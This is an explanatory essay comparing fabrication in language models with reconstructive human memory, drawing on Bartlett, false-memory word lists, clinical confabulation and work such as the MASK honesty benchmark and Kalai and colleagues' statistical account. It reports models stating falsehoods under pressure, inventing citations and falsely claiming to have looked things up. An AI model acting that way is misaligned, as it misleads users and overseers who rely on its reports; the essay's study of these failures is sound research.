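# Plausible reconstruction and faithful report: what the psychology of memory suggests about fabrication in language models

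## What a faithful report is, and what a language model can report on

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. People now ask these programs what a statute provides, what a long document contains, whether a piece of work is finished and why they gave a particular answer. The replies are nearly always fluent, but some are false, and their wording gives no hint of it. Psychologists have studied a similar failure in human memory for about a century. People rebuild the past from fragments and expectations, and they can sincerely give a detailed account that is wrong. That research produced methods for questioning witnesses and judging their answers, some of which can be tried on models.

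In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) asked Llama 2, a model from Meta, to describe detritivores, the animals that feed on dead organic matter. The model produced a short description. When they then asked for a citation, it supplied a paper that does not exist, together with a summary of it.

Invented references became less common once models could search the web, according to RPI Library's *I can’t find the citations that ChatGPT gave me*, a help page last updated in November 2025. They still appear, however. In WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026), librarians describe a growing number of requests for documents that nobody can find. Retraction Watch reported on a Springer journal article in which a hospital librarian found that 12 of the 14 references did not exist. Language models often produce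 such lists, but the article's author says that the references were included by mistake. A search showed that the references were false but could not show where they came from.

### Records and reconstructions

A *record* is anything one can check a report against: a document, a conversation, an activity log, a fact in the world or a measured internal state. *Reconstruction* means producing an account from fragments and general expectations instead of reading it off a stored copy. Llama's citation was a reconstruction. It had the form of a reference, but no such paper exists. Reconstruction is not a fault in itself, since the result may well be right, but a reader cannot see which parts a record supports.

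A *faithful report* contains what the record supports, marks inferences and gaps as such, and presents nothing else as if it came from the record. Llama could have met that standard, even if it could not identify any papers on detritivores, by replying that it had written the description without consulting a source.

Machine-learning researchers use "faithful" more narrowly. *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark for errors in scientific text, follows the usual definitions, in which factuality is agreement with the real world and faithfulness is strict consistency with a source text, whether or not the source is right. A faithful report in the wider sense may have to agree with the world or with a source text, depending on what it is about.

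### Accuracy, honesty and calibration

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accuracy from honesty, which many tests of "honesty" conflate. Accuracy is whether what a model believes is true, and honesty is whether what it states matches what it believes. A lie is a statement that differs from the model's belief, made so that the hearer will take it for true. One test item concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 percent. Suppose a model gives that figure in answer to a neutral question, but writes 4 percent in a press release for an official who wants good news. The model is accurate but dishonest. If it gave 9 percent both times, it would be honest but inaccurate.

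People disagree about whether programs have beliefs, so Ren and colleagues define belief by behaviour. They first give the model a prompt that pressures it to say something false. Then they ask about the same point three times without pressure, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no items, and count a consistent answer as the belief. They tested 30 models from early 2025, and none was explicitly honest on more than 46 percent of the items. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). Those models are now well out of date, and the test infers the intent to mislead from the scenario instead of measuring it, but the result does show that a model that knows more is not necessarily more likely to state what it knows.

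The test also has a "no belief" category for models whose neutral answers are inconsistent with each other. An invented citation that changes each time the model is asked would fall into this category and would not count as a lie. So a model can pass a test of honesty and still give an unfaithful report, as a sincere witness can.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the standard example of a calibrated forecaster, for whom it rains on 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. Calibration is a property of many answers together. A respondent who is right half the time and gives every answer 50 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but those ratings don't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

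### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, many billions of numbers set during training. In *pretraining*, the developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The weights do not store the text in a form that can be looked up, although models can recite some often-repeated passages word for word. A model's *parametric knowledge* is what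 it can produce from its weights alone, with no source text in its input.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives an example of this with a factual question. The cancer drug sotorasib targets a protein variant called KRAS G12C. When asked for the target several times in identical words, a model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes, just as fluently, G12D. Both answers evidently had an appreciable probability, and random sampling decided which one appeared.

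*Post-training* makes an assistant out of a program that continues text. Developers train the model further on sample conversations, then use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The scores come from human raters, other models or automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs. The model still produces its answer one token at a time, and in ordinary use its weights no longer change.

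A model can get information specific to the occasion only from its *context*, which consists of the instructions, documents, search results and conversation so far, including its own earlier output. The context window is the maximum amount of text the context can hold. When a model works as an agent, it writes commands, and other software runs them and adds the results to the context as more text.

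### Four objects of report

A model asked where a passage appears in a book can answer "page 212" in four settings, each with its own record.

| What the report is about | Example | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Facts learned in training | "It is on page 212," with no text supplied | The world: here, the printed book |
| Text in the context | "It is on page 212," with the book supplied as a file | The file |
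| The model's own actions | "I looked it up, and it is on page 212" | The activity log |
| The model's own reasons or internal states | "I settled on page 212 because the topic comes up late in the book" | Measurements of the model's internal workings |

When a model states a fact it learned in training, we can judge whether the statement is correct only by checking it against the world, through a library, a database or an experiment. The user does not have the training text, and neither does the model while it answers. Even if they did, matching the text would not make the answer true, since a model that has absorbed a popular misconception reproduces its training text well and misinforms the person who asked.

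When the source text is in the context, the whole record is available, and a checker can compare a report with it line by line. Berberette and colleagues illustrate two ways of departing from the record with a Spanish sentence about a boy who jumped over a creek. A translation that mentions a girl and a river contradicts the original, while one that mentions a "large creek" adds a detail the original does not give. The added detail is unfaithful even if the creek was large, so checking it against the world could not expose the problem. Conversely, if a file has the wrong page numbers, a faithful answer gives the wrong page and attributes it to the file.

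Web search lets a model answer from text in its context instead of from its weights. RPI Library attributes the remaining citation errors to outdated search indexes, sites that block the search, and faulty summaries. A checker then has to compare the answer with the retrieved page and also check that the page itself is accurate.

Checking a model's report of its actions requires a log in which the surrounding software records the searches, commands and opened files in order. A list of steps that the model writes at the end can't serve as this check, because it is another report. If a model cites page 212 and says "I looked it up", that claim can be false even when the page is correct, and a reader who checks only the page will miss it. In a short task the log may still be in the context, where the model can read it, but in a long task the early steps may have dropped out, so the model has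 to reconstruct them. Even a full log can show that the model opened a file without showing whether the contents affected the answer.

The book and the log don't show why the model settled on page 212. The only record of that is internal measurement. Researchers can read the activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it computes an answer, or change them and see whether the answer changes. These measurements are partial and need interpretation. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but researchers need to measure whether this text matches the computation before treating it as a record. *Self-report* is the general term for a model's statements about its own actions, reasons or internal states.

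Real answers often report on several of these objects at once. To verify "I checked the contract, and clause 9 allows it, which is normal in this industry", a reader needs a log for the first claim, the contract for the second and some knowledge of the industry for the third.

### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

Machine-learning researchers usually call a confident false output a *hallucination*. The word first referred to text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a supplied source, but it now covers almost any factual failure. In psychiatry it means a sensory experience without an external stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) object in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that a language model has no sensory experiences to mistake for real ones, and that the word implies consciousness. They prefer *confabulation*, the clinical term for false memories that a patient produces without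 meaning to deceive. Prior knowledge, expectation and context shape those memories, which fairly describes model output too. Smith and colleagues admit that fewer people know the word. They also compare a model to the brain's left hemisphere working without the right, and human oversight to the missing hemisphere. This analogy is much weaker, since nothing in a model's design corresponds to the hemispheres, and the case for *confabulation* does not need it.

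In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, the psychiatric researchers de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) reserve "hallucination" for speech recognition software, which has an audio signal to misread and can insert words into a transcript when the recording holds only noise or silence. They use "confabulation" for text models, whose observable behaviour resembles that of patients who confabulate. The mechanisms differ, because a patient who confabulates is a conscious person with a failure of memory or monitoring, while a language model has no memory of past experiences that could fail. They don't call it confabulation when a model repeats an error in its training data, because such a model is merely misinformed.

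Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that the term "confabulation" is kinder to people with mental illness, and that healthy people confabulate too. They also defend the behaviour as a by-product of storytelling. A classifier that rates how story-like a text is, from 0 to 1, scored hallucinated responses higher than truthful ones in three sets of dialogues. This is weak evidence for a claim about models. In one set the averages were 0.62 and 0.52, but people wrote the hallucinated responses. In the set where ChatGPT wrote them, the averages were 0.655 and 0.638, a small difference compared with the spread of the scores.

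Some philosophers reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation" in favour of *bullshit*, which Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced with indifference to the truth, unlike a lie, whose teller keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. On this view, a program built to produce likely text is indifferent to truth by design. Their best argument is that a model produces true and false sentences in the same way, whereas the other two words suggest that something unusual happens when the output is false. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, agrees that models can bullshit, in the sense of answering a factual question without first assessing the answer for truth. But she argues that they need not, given suitable guardrails, so the charge depends on how a particular system is built. Her reply looks stronger now that training often rewards correct answers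 and many products search before they respond, but it does not refute the argument that true and false sentences come from the same process.

All three words are borrowed from descriptions of human minds. Gunkel and Coghlan, cited in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), observe that the advocates of "bullshit" use the same kind of anthropomorphic language that many of them want to abolish. Gunkel and Coghlan do not object to metaphor, but they find the other two words more apt. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that psychological vocabulary can assume the understanding or agency that is in dispute. Even "ChatGPT says" presents the program as a speaker. They ask for terms based on how the systems are organised and what they demonstrably do, though they do not think every psychological description of a machine is wrong.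 "Confabulation" is open to their objection because the word takes its meaning from patients who believe their own stories.

A more practical difficulty is that researchers have given "confabulation" nearly opposite technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, in that it changes with the random seed, as the sotorasib answer did. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for an error that persists whatever the wording or the sampling settings, perhaps because the model lacks the relevant knowledge or can't access it. That paper calls errors that occur even though the model has the knowledge "semantic illusions", after a question that people also get wrong, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.

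Here *confabulation* is used broadly to mean a fluent report that is false or unfounded, made without intent to deceive and without a sign that it is unfounded. The term describes the relation between a report and its record, and implies nothing about experience or belief. A correct page number can count as confabulation if the model guessed it but presents it as something it looked up. An error learned from bad training data can also count, because someone who sees a single answer cannot tell this kind of error from the other kinds of confabulation. A wrong answer is a *recoverable error* if some rewording of the question corrects it, and a *persistent error* if none does. "Hallucination" appears only in accounts of studies that use the word.

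## Why human memory fills gaps with plausible detail

Clinical confabulation is rare, but it arises from the same process everyone uses to remember. Psychologists have measured how often healthy people misremember under controlled conditions, and neuropsychologists have tried to explain why some patients confabulate constantly.

### From fragments to an account

*The Cognitive Neuroscience of Constructive Memory* (Schacter, Norman and Koutstaal, 1998) divides remembering into steps. An experience enters memory as a set of features, such as sights, sounds, what the person made of them and what the person did. Different parts of the brain hold different features. A sparse pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, links the features and works as an index to the episode. If the links are weak, the person later recalls fragments without the time or place they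 belong to. If several similar episodes share an index, the person remembers what they have in common, the *gist*, but loses *verbatim* memory, the exact details that distinguished them.

Retrieval starts from a cue, such as a question, which reactivates some of a memory's features. Activation then spreads from those to the rest, a step Schacter and colleagues call pattern completion. The person then has to judge whether the result is a memory, a fantasy or a passing thought, and, if it is a memory, whether it belongs to a different occasion. People treat vividness and detail as evidence that a memory is real, and someone who accepts weak evidence will accept more images of things that never happened.

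People can fill gaps in their memory of an episode with general knowledge of what that kind of place or event usually contains, which psychologists call a *schema*. In 1981 William Brewer and James Treyens had participants wait briefly in a room arranged as a graduate student's office, then took them elsewhere and asked them to recall what was in the office. Some listed books, although there were none. Participants who correctly reported a desk may also have inferred it from the same general knowledge rather than remembered it.

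### Bartlett's story

Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, made this view of memory famous with experiments he began in 1913 and collected in his book *Remembering* (1932). *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (Wagoner, 2015) describes the procedure. Students, colleagues and other Cambridge residents read a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", twice at normal speed. They wrote it out from memory about 15 minutes later and again at growing intervals, in one case after ten years.

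In the tale, two young men go to a river to hunt seals and meet a war party in canoes. One of the young men joins the party. During the fighting he hears the warriors say he is wounded, though he feels nothing, and he concludes that they are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies. Bartlett wanted to see what educated English readers would do with a story that lacked the order they expected.

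Participants changed the story so that it made more sense to them. Seal hunting became fishing, canoes became boats, and the place names changed and then disappeared. Many readers took the black thing for the man's breath, and at least one took it for his soul. One participant found the story easier to follow after deciding that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan. These interpretations often appeared first as remarks about the story, then replaced the original details in later versions. Participants made other changes, such as turning seals into fish, without noticing.

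The largest changes came in the first retelling, and later retellings kept its form. In a later experiment, Kay read the original aloud again after each attempt, but participants still reproduced their own first versions.

Bartlett gave selected examples and no statistics, so his book doesn't show how common each change was. He also played down accuracy in his instructions, to keep the task close to everyday life. This allows a simpler explanation, that people knew they had forgotten parts and made something up to complete the story. Gauld and Stephenson tested this in 1967 by telling participants to write down only what they were sure they remembered, and found few errors. But their participants wrote immediately after hearing the story, and the experimenters counted only extreme departures from the text. Wagoner observes that one would expect few errors under those conditions.

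Bergman and Roediger (1999) ran a better test in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* They tested participants on the same story after 15 minutes and after a week, then retested those they could trace after six months. They classed each item as accurate, omitted, slightly distorted or seriously distorted, and gave some participants strict instructions and others loose ones. The instructions seemed to matter at 15 minutes but made no difference a week later. In both groups, people forgot more with time, and a growing share of what they recalled was distorted. At long delays they also added statements that were not in the story. Conscious invention may therefore explain some of the early errors, but it does not explain why distortion grows.

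These results do not mean that memory is generally unreliable. Ost and Costall (2002), in *Misremembering Bartlett*, point out that Bartlett also recorded impressively accurate recall and tried to explain it within the same theory. One of his twenty readers could still give the proper names after ten years. Reconstruction can also lead to the right answer. Wagoner and Gillespie (2014) asked pairs of people to recall the tale together. One man proposed that two men were hunting, his partner objected that they were looking for seals, and they settled on hunting seals, which is correct. The errors people make can also change with their expectations. Several participants in the 2014 study said that the hero was himself a ghost, which nobody in Bartlett's data had said ninety years earlier. The researchers suspect the influence of films such as *The Sixth Sense*, in which the main character turns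 out to be dead.

### Lists with a word missing

A story's plot encourages people to fill gaps in their memory of it, but Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, produced strong false memories using only lists of words. They used a method that James Deese had published in 1959. Each list contains words that people associate with a theme word but omits the theme word itself. A list for *sleep* includes *bed, rest, awake, tired* and *dream*.

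In the first experiment, 36 undergraduates heard six lists of 12 words and wrote down each list immediately afterwards, with instructions not to guess. They recalled 65 percent of the words they had heard. For 40 percent of the lists, they also wrote down the theme word, which was not on the list. All other wrong words together appeared on only 14 percent of the lists, whereas random guessing would have produced more varied errors. The theme word tended to come late, with 63 percent of these errors in the last fifth of what a person wrote and 2 percent in the first fifth.

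| Word on the test | Rated as heard | Rated as heard, and sure of it |
|---|---|---|
| Heard in a list | 86% | 75% |
| Missing theme word | 84% | 58% |
| Weakly related, not heard | 21% | close to 0% |
| Unrelated, not heard | 2% | close to 0% |

The second experiment used lists of 15 words and 30 new students. False recall of the theme word rose to 55 percent, compared with 47 percent for words the students had actually heard in the middle of a list. This time, students who recognised a word also had to say whether they *remembered* hearing it, for instance the speaker's voice or the word before it, or merely *knew* that it had been there. For lists they had already tried to recall, they claimed to remember 72 percent of the theme words they falsely recognised, the same proportion as for the real words they recognised. Recalling a list also raised later false recognition of its theme word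 from 72 to 81 percent, apparently because students who had produced the false word could then remember producing it.

Psychologists have two main explanations. The first is that people think of *sleep* while listening and later mistake their own thought for a word they heard. Deese's data fit this explanation, since false recall across his 36 lists correlated at 0.87 with how readily the listed words call the theme word to mind. The second is that people who hear many similar words remember the gist well but the exact words poorly, and *sleep* matches the gist. *Escape from illusion* (Dodson, Koutstaal and Schacter, 2000) cites an experiment with pictures that favours the second explanation. People who had seen many photographs of cars or shoes falsely recognised new ones, and they are unlikely to have imagined those exact photographs beforehand. But college students make this error much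 less often with pictures than with word lists, so confusion between thought and perception may well add to the effect of gist.

Falsely remembering a theme word, which fits a list but was not on it, depends on having learned something from the list. When Arndt and Hirshman increased the number of related words in a list from 4 to 16, recognition of real words rose only from 58 to 61 percent, while false recognition of the theme word rose from 41 to 67 percent. Schacter, Verfaellie and Pradere (1996), in *The Neuropsychology of Memory Illusions*, gave such lists to patients with amnesia, who falsely recognised fewer theme words than healthy people did because they had not kept the list's general meaning. In healthy people, that meaning outlasts the details. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) report that correct recall declines over time, whereas false recall of the theme word stays high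 or even rises. *Bartlett revisited* found the same pattern when it combined these lists with Bartlett's methods, so that one person's recall became the next person's list. The real words dropped out along the chain while the theme word persisted.

Warning people about false recognition reduces it but does not eliminate it. Gallo, Roberts and Seamon (1997), in *Remembering words not presented in lists*, compared three groups. They gave one group no warning, urged another to minimize false recognitions, and explained the illusion to the third. The third group falsely recognized fewer theme words than either of the others, but still made many errors. Dodson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a warning given only at the test, after people had studied the lists, did not reduce false recognition. This is probably because people warned in advance can work out the theme word as they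 listen and note that it is absent, while people warned at the test no longer have the list to check.

Clearer memories of the studied words reduced errors more than caution did. When McDermott had participants study and recall the same lists five times, false recall fell from 57 to 32 percent, while correct recall rose from about 40 to nearly 80 percent. Showing a distinctive drawing with each word also greatly reduced false recognition in young adults. Studying words for their meaning, however, improves correct recall but either doesn't change false recall or increases it. After repeated study, older adults recognised more of the studied words but made as many false recognitions as before, probably because they were strengthening their memory of the gist without adding detail.

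### Why filling gaps is a sensible policy

There is a good argument for a memory that fills gaps with plausible detail rather than leaving them blank. A memory trace is noisy, and knowledge of what usually happens is information too, so an estimate that combines the two will on average be closer to the truth than one that uses the trace alone. Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan developed an argument of this kind in 1991 for a simple case, memory for the position of a dot in a circle. People systematically misplace the dots toward the middle of the region in which they saw them.

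Suppose that someone's bus ride to work takes 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes from day to day. Suppose also that this person's memory of any single ride is unbiased but noisy, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. If both spreads follow the normal bell curve, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is a weighted mean of the remembered time *m* and the usual time μ:

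estimate = w × m + (1 − w) × μ, where w = S² / (S² + N²)

Here S is the spread of real journeys and N is the noise in memory. With S = 3 and N = 4, w is 9/25, or 0.36. For a trace of 34 minutes, the best estimate is 0.36 × 34 + 0.64 × 30, which is about 31.4 minutes. Over many rides, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 4 minutes for someone who relies on the trace alone and 3 minutes for someone who always answers "30". Combining the two reduces the typical error to 2.4 minutes.

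On a day when the bus broke down and the ride took 39 minutes, the trace is still right on average, but the same formula pulls the estimates toward 30, so they centre on 33.2 minutes. Their typical error is 5.9 minutes, against 4 for the trace alone. In this example, the combination has a smaller typical error than the trace for rides within 5.8 minutes of the usual time, which are about 95 percent of all rides. It has a larger one for the remaining 5 percent, which are the rides people are most likely to ask about.

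The experiments show the same trade-off. A reader who turns an obscure episode into a familiar one usually understands the writer correctly, but in "The War of the Ghosts" the familiar reading is often wrong. Offices usually contain books, and a long list of words about sleep could easily include *sleep*, but the experimenters deliberately left these out. Because they chose unusual cases, their error rates are poor evidence of how often memory fails in ordinary life.

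The argument shows that filling in can be a good policy, but it doesn't show that brains carry out this calculation. It also assumes that the expectations are accurate. In a 1947 study of rumour, Allport and Postman showed people a drawing of a subway scene in which a white man holds a razor, and had them pass a description of it from one person to the next. In more than half of the trials, the descriptions came to place the razor in a Black man's hand. A prejudice enters the formula as an expectation, just as a bus timetable does. Nor does a low average error make a report faithful. The passenger who answers "33 minutes" has given a reasonable estimate, but the listener can't tell that nearly two thirds of its weight comes from other days.

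### When the check fails

Doctors most often report clinical confabulation in Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder that follows brain damage from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). Confabulation also occurs in Alzheimer's disease, after head injuries and after the rupture of an artery that supplies the lower frontal lobes. StatPearls, a medical reference work, distinguishes two forms. A *provoked* confabulation answers a question, as when a patient asked to name the forty-fourth president of the United States gives a wrong name instead of saying "I don't know". A *spontaneous* one comes unprompted, perhaps during a dinner conversation. Patients sometimes act on what they say. In a book chapter titled *Confabulation*, the neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch (1995) mentions one who treated the nurses as office staff and another who kept trying to go home from the hospital in the evening.

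Moscovitch's main case is HW, a 61-year-old man with widespread frontal damage after surgery for a burst aneurysm. HW said he had been married for about four months, when he had been married for over 30 years. He also gave nearly correct ages for his grown-up children, laughed at the discrepancy, and explained that he and his wife had adopted them. Moscovitch calls the four months a primary confabulation and the adoption a secondary one, which HW produced to reconcile the first with what he knew about his children.

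StatPearls still gives the old hypothesis that patients invent material to fill holes in their memory. This fits the adoption story well enough but does not explain the four months. Moscovitch has further evidence against it. When confabulating patients fail to answer correctly, they most often give no answer, which we would not expect if they were driven to cover gaps. The severity of memory loss does not predict who confabulates, and in some patients the confabulation clears up while the amnesia remains. A memory gap may be necessary for confabulation, but something else must also go wrong.

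Moscovitch attributes confabulation to a failure of *strategic retrieval*. Some cues, such as "Where is Paris?", bring a memory back almost automatically. Others, such as "When were you last in Paris?", require a deliberate search, followed by a check of the result against the goal and other knowledge. Damage to the frontal lobes impairs both the search and the check, so patients state wrong results without catching them. To test this, he gave patients single words and asked for a personal memory or a historical event from before their birth, a task that requires extensive searching. Of four confabulating patients, one produced nothing. The other three needed more prompting than patients with ordinary amnesia, and when they did respond, they confabulated on half the trials. One, given the word "assassination", described a contest between David and Goliath, with a rifle against a slingshot,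 in which Goliath died by accident. The sample is very small, but the historical errors show that the failure can extend beyond a person's own past.

Armin Schnider proposes an earlier and narrower fault. He argues that the brain normally suppresses a memory that has no bearing on the present before the person has thought about it. When that filter fails, an old memory feels current, and the patient acts on it. He showed patients a series of pictures, some of which recurred, and later showed the same pictures in a new order, asking only about repetitions within the current run. Spontaneous confabulators increasingly mistook pictures from the earlier run for repetitions within the current one. The theory explains well why a patient would get up to leave for home or for a job they gave up long ago. It explains Goliath and the rifle less well, because that cannot be an old memory out of place.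 Moscovitch had raised the same objection to earlier theories of disordered time. Schnider can reply that his filter explains spontaneous confabulation, and that a strange answer to an examiner's question has a different cause.

Marcia Johnson's explanation starts from the fact that healthy people constantly judge whether a mental image comes from perception or imagination. Memories of real events tend to carry more sensory detail and more of their setting. A patient who no longer weighs such evidence, or who needs very little of it, will mistake a passing thought for a memory of a real event. This explanation fits cases in which the source of the material is known. One patient noticed a painting of the sea in the examiner's office and then described his life as a sailor. HW once took Moscovitch for an insurance salesman after they had talked about a friend who was one. Moscovitch accepts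 that patients lose track of sources, but considers this a symptom of poor strategic retrieval rather than the cause.

The location of the damage does not show which account is right, because all of them point to the frontal lobes and most patients have damage in the same lower and inner parts. But the accounts differ on why HW said he had been married for four months. Moscovitch would say that HW did not check the answer against his children's ages before giving it. Schnider would look for a memory from the early months of the marriage that had come up as if it were current, and Johnson would look for a thought that HW had mistaken for a fact.

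In all three theories, the patient's brain completes patterns and draws on general knowledge as anyone's does, with no special mechanism for making things up. The theories disagree about which later safeguard has stopped working. Moscovitch argues that we all confabulate, but in distortions too small to matter, and that working frontal lobes catch most of the large ones.

If the fault lies in how a patient checks memories, supplying the missing fact may not correct a false one. The interviewer told HW how long he had been married according to his record, and asked whether 30 years sounded more reasonable than four months. HW said no. He agreed that the situation was very strange, but still believed he had been married for four months. Other patients, just as indifferent, give up a false story as soon as the examiner objects, so a patient who backs down has not necessarily checked the story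 either.

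## Why language models fill gaps with plausible detail

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model had learned the form of a birthday in training but not Kalai's date, and it produced a date anyway.

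### The statistical argument

Kalai and his co-authors, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove that pretraining leads to errors even if every statement in the training text is true and many of them admit ignorance. Their proof shows that producing valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from errors. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in May 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

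Suppose a finite set of plausible texts consists of valid texts, V, and errors, E. For a question about one person's birthday, V contains the true date and "I don't know", and E contains the 364 wrong dates. Let p be the distribution that the training text comes from, and assume it gives errors no probability. Let q be the distribution the model learns from a finite sample of p. The model's error rate is the total probability that q gives to E.

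Now imagine a quiz. Half of its items are valid texts drawn from p, and half are errors picked at random from E, all equally likely. The task is to label each item as valid or as an error. Any language model can take this quiz if we read its probabilities as answers: an item counts as "valid" if q gives it more than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an "error" otherwise. The theorem relates the model's mistakes on the quiz to its mistakes when it writes:

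error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability of the texts above the threshold under p and under q.

The proof has two cases, one for each kind of mistake. In the first, the model labels an error as valid, which means it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. The text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears there. In the second, the model labels valid texts as errors because their probability falls below the threshold. Suppose these texts have a total probability of m under p, so that they make up m/2 of the quiz. The model's own probability below the threshold must also total m, give or take δ. Each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the probability below the threshold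 must go to errors.

A model with no information about someone's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error and gets half of the quiz wrong. With two valid answers and δ = 0, the lower bound on its error rate is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 percent, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7 percent.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a common factor would make the training text more probable, and training is a search for such improvements. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, since even a model that assigns every text the same probability would have it. Consistent with this argument, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

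### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate of a base model, one that has only been through pretraining. A question is a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once, and the *singleton rate* is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. If the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else, the singleton rate is 20 percent. A base model should then give a wrong date for at least about 20 percent of birthday questions.

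Counting the facts that appear only once, which a model could memorise, gives an estimate of the facts that never appear. Alan Turing found that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birthday statements appear only once, about a fifth of further questions from the same source will concern people the training text never covered. A model could therefore recall all 200 of those birthdays and still get about 20 percent of the questions wrong.

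The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples. For N = 1,000, the third term is about 2.4, so the bound is uninformative. The bound approaches 20 percent only as N grows. With the same singleton rate and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8 percent for a million statements and 18 percent for 100 million. The bound is nearly tight, because one calibrated method has an error rate barely above the singleton rate.

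Models rarely get a country's capital wrong because all capitals appear many times in the training data, but frequency doesn't explain why models invent references. Publications are usually mentioned on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet models have been notorious for getting them wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but it means that the best-known example of fabrication has a cause other than rarity in the training data.

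The theorem's assumptions are also open to objection. It assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training text, which the authors call unrealistic. They expect a mismatch to raise the error rate, but people who mostly ask about celebrities will see fewer errors than the singleton rate implies. Real facts are also seldom as arbitrary as birthdays. A footballer's name, for example, is some evidence of nationality, so a guess may well be right. The assumption that all the training text is true matters less, because false statements in it would only add to the errors.

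The bound's most important limit is that it applies to calibrated models. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. It puts all its probability on a reply that may never follow the question in the training text, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues also describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and declines everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, although benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining discourage this.

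### A gate that responds to familiar names

To abstain at the right moment, a model needs some internal difference between questions it can answer and those it can't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a difference in Gemma 2, a family of small Google models. They sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs by whether the model could give correct facts about them. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into many components, to look for components that respond almost exclusively to known or to unknown names. One component is active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", "Turquoise Submarine" and an invented player called Wilson Brown.

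These components affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" component in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the component from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Because the components come from the base model, post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal.

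The "unknown" component also interferes with recall. Models use *attention* to move information between tokens, and certain attention units retrieve a person's attributes from the tokens of their name. Strengthening the "unknown" component made these units attend less to the name, even when the model had the relevant facts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, it added "Pickleball". When they asked which sport he plays in a chat, it replied that it had no definite record of such a person. In chats, a group of components that the researchers label "can't answer" is active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" components, which suppress the "can't answer"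 group, so the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" components for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess.

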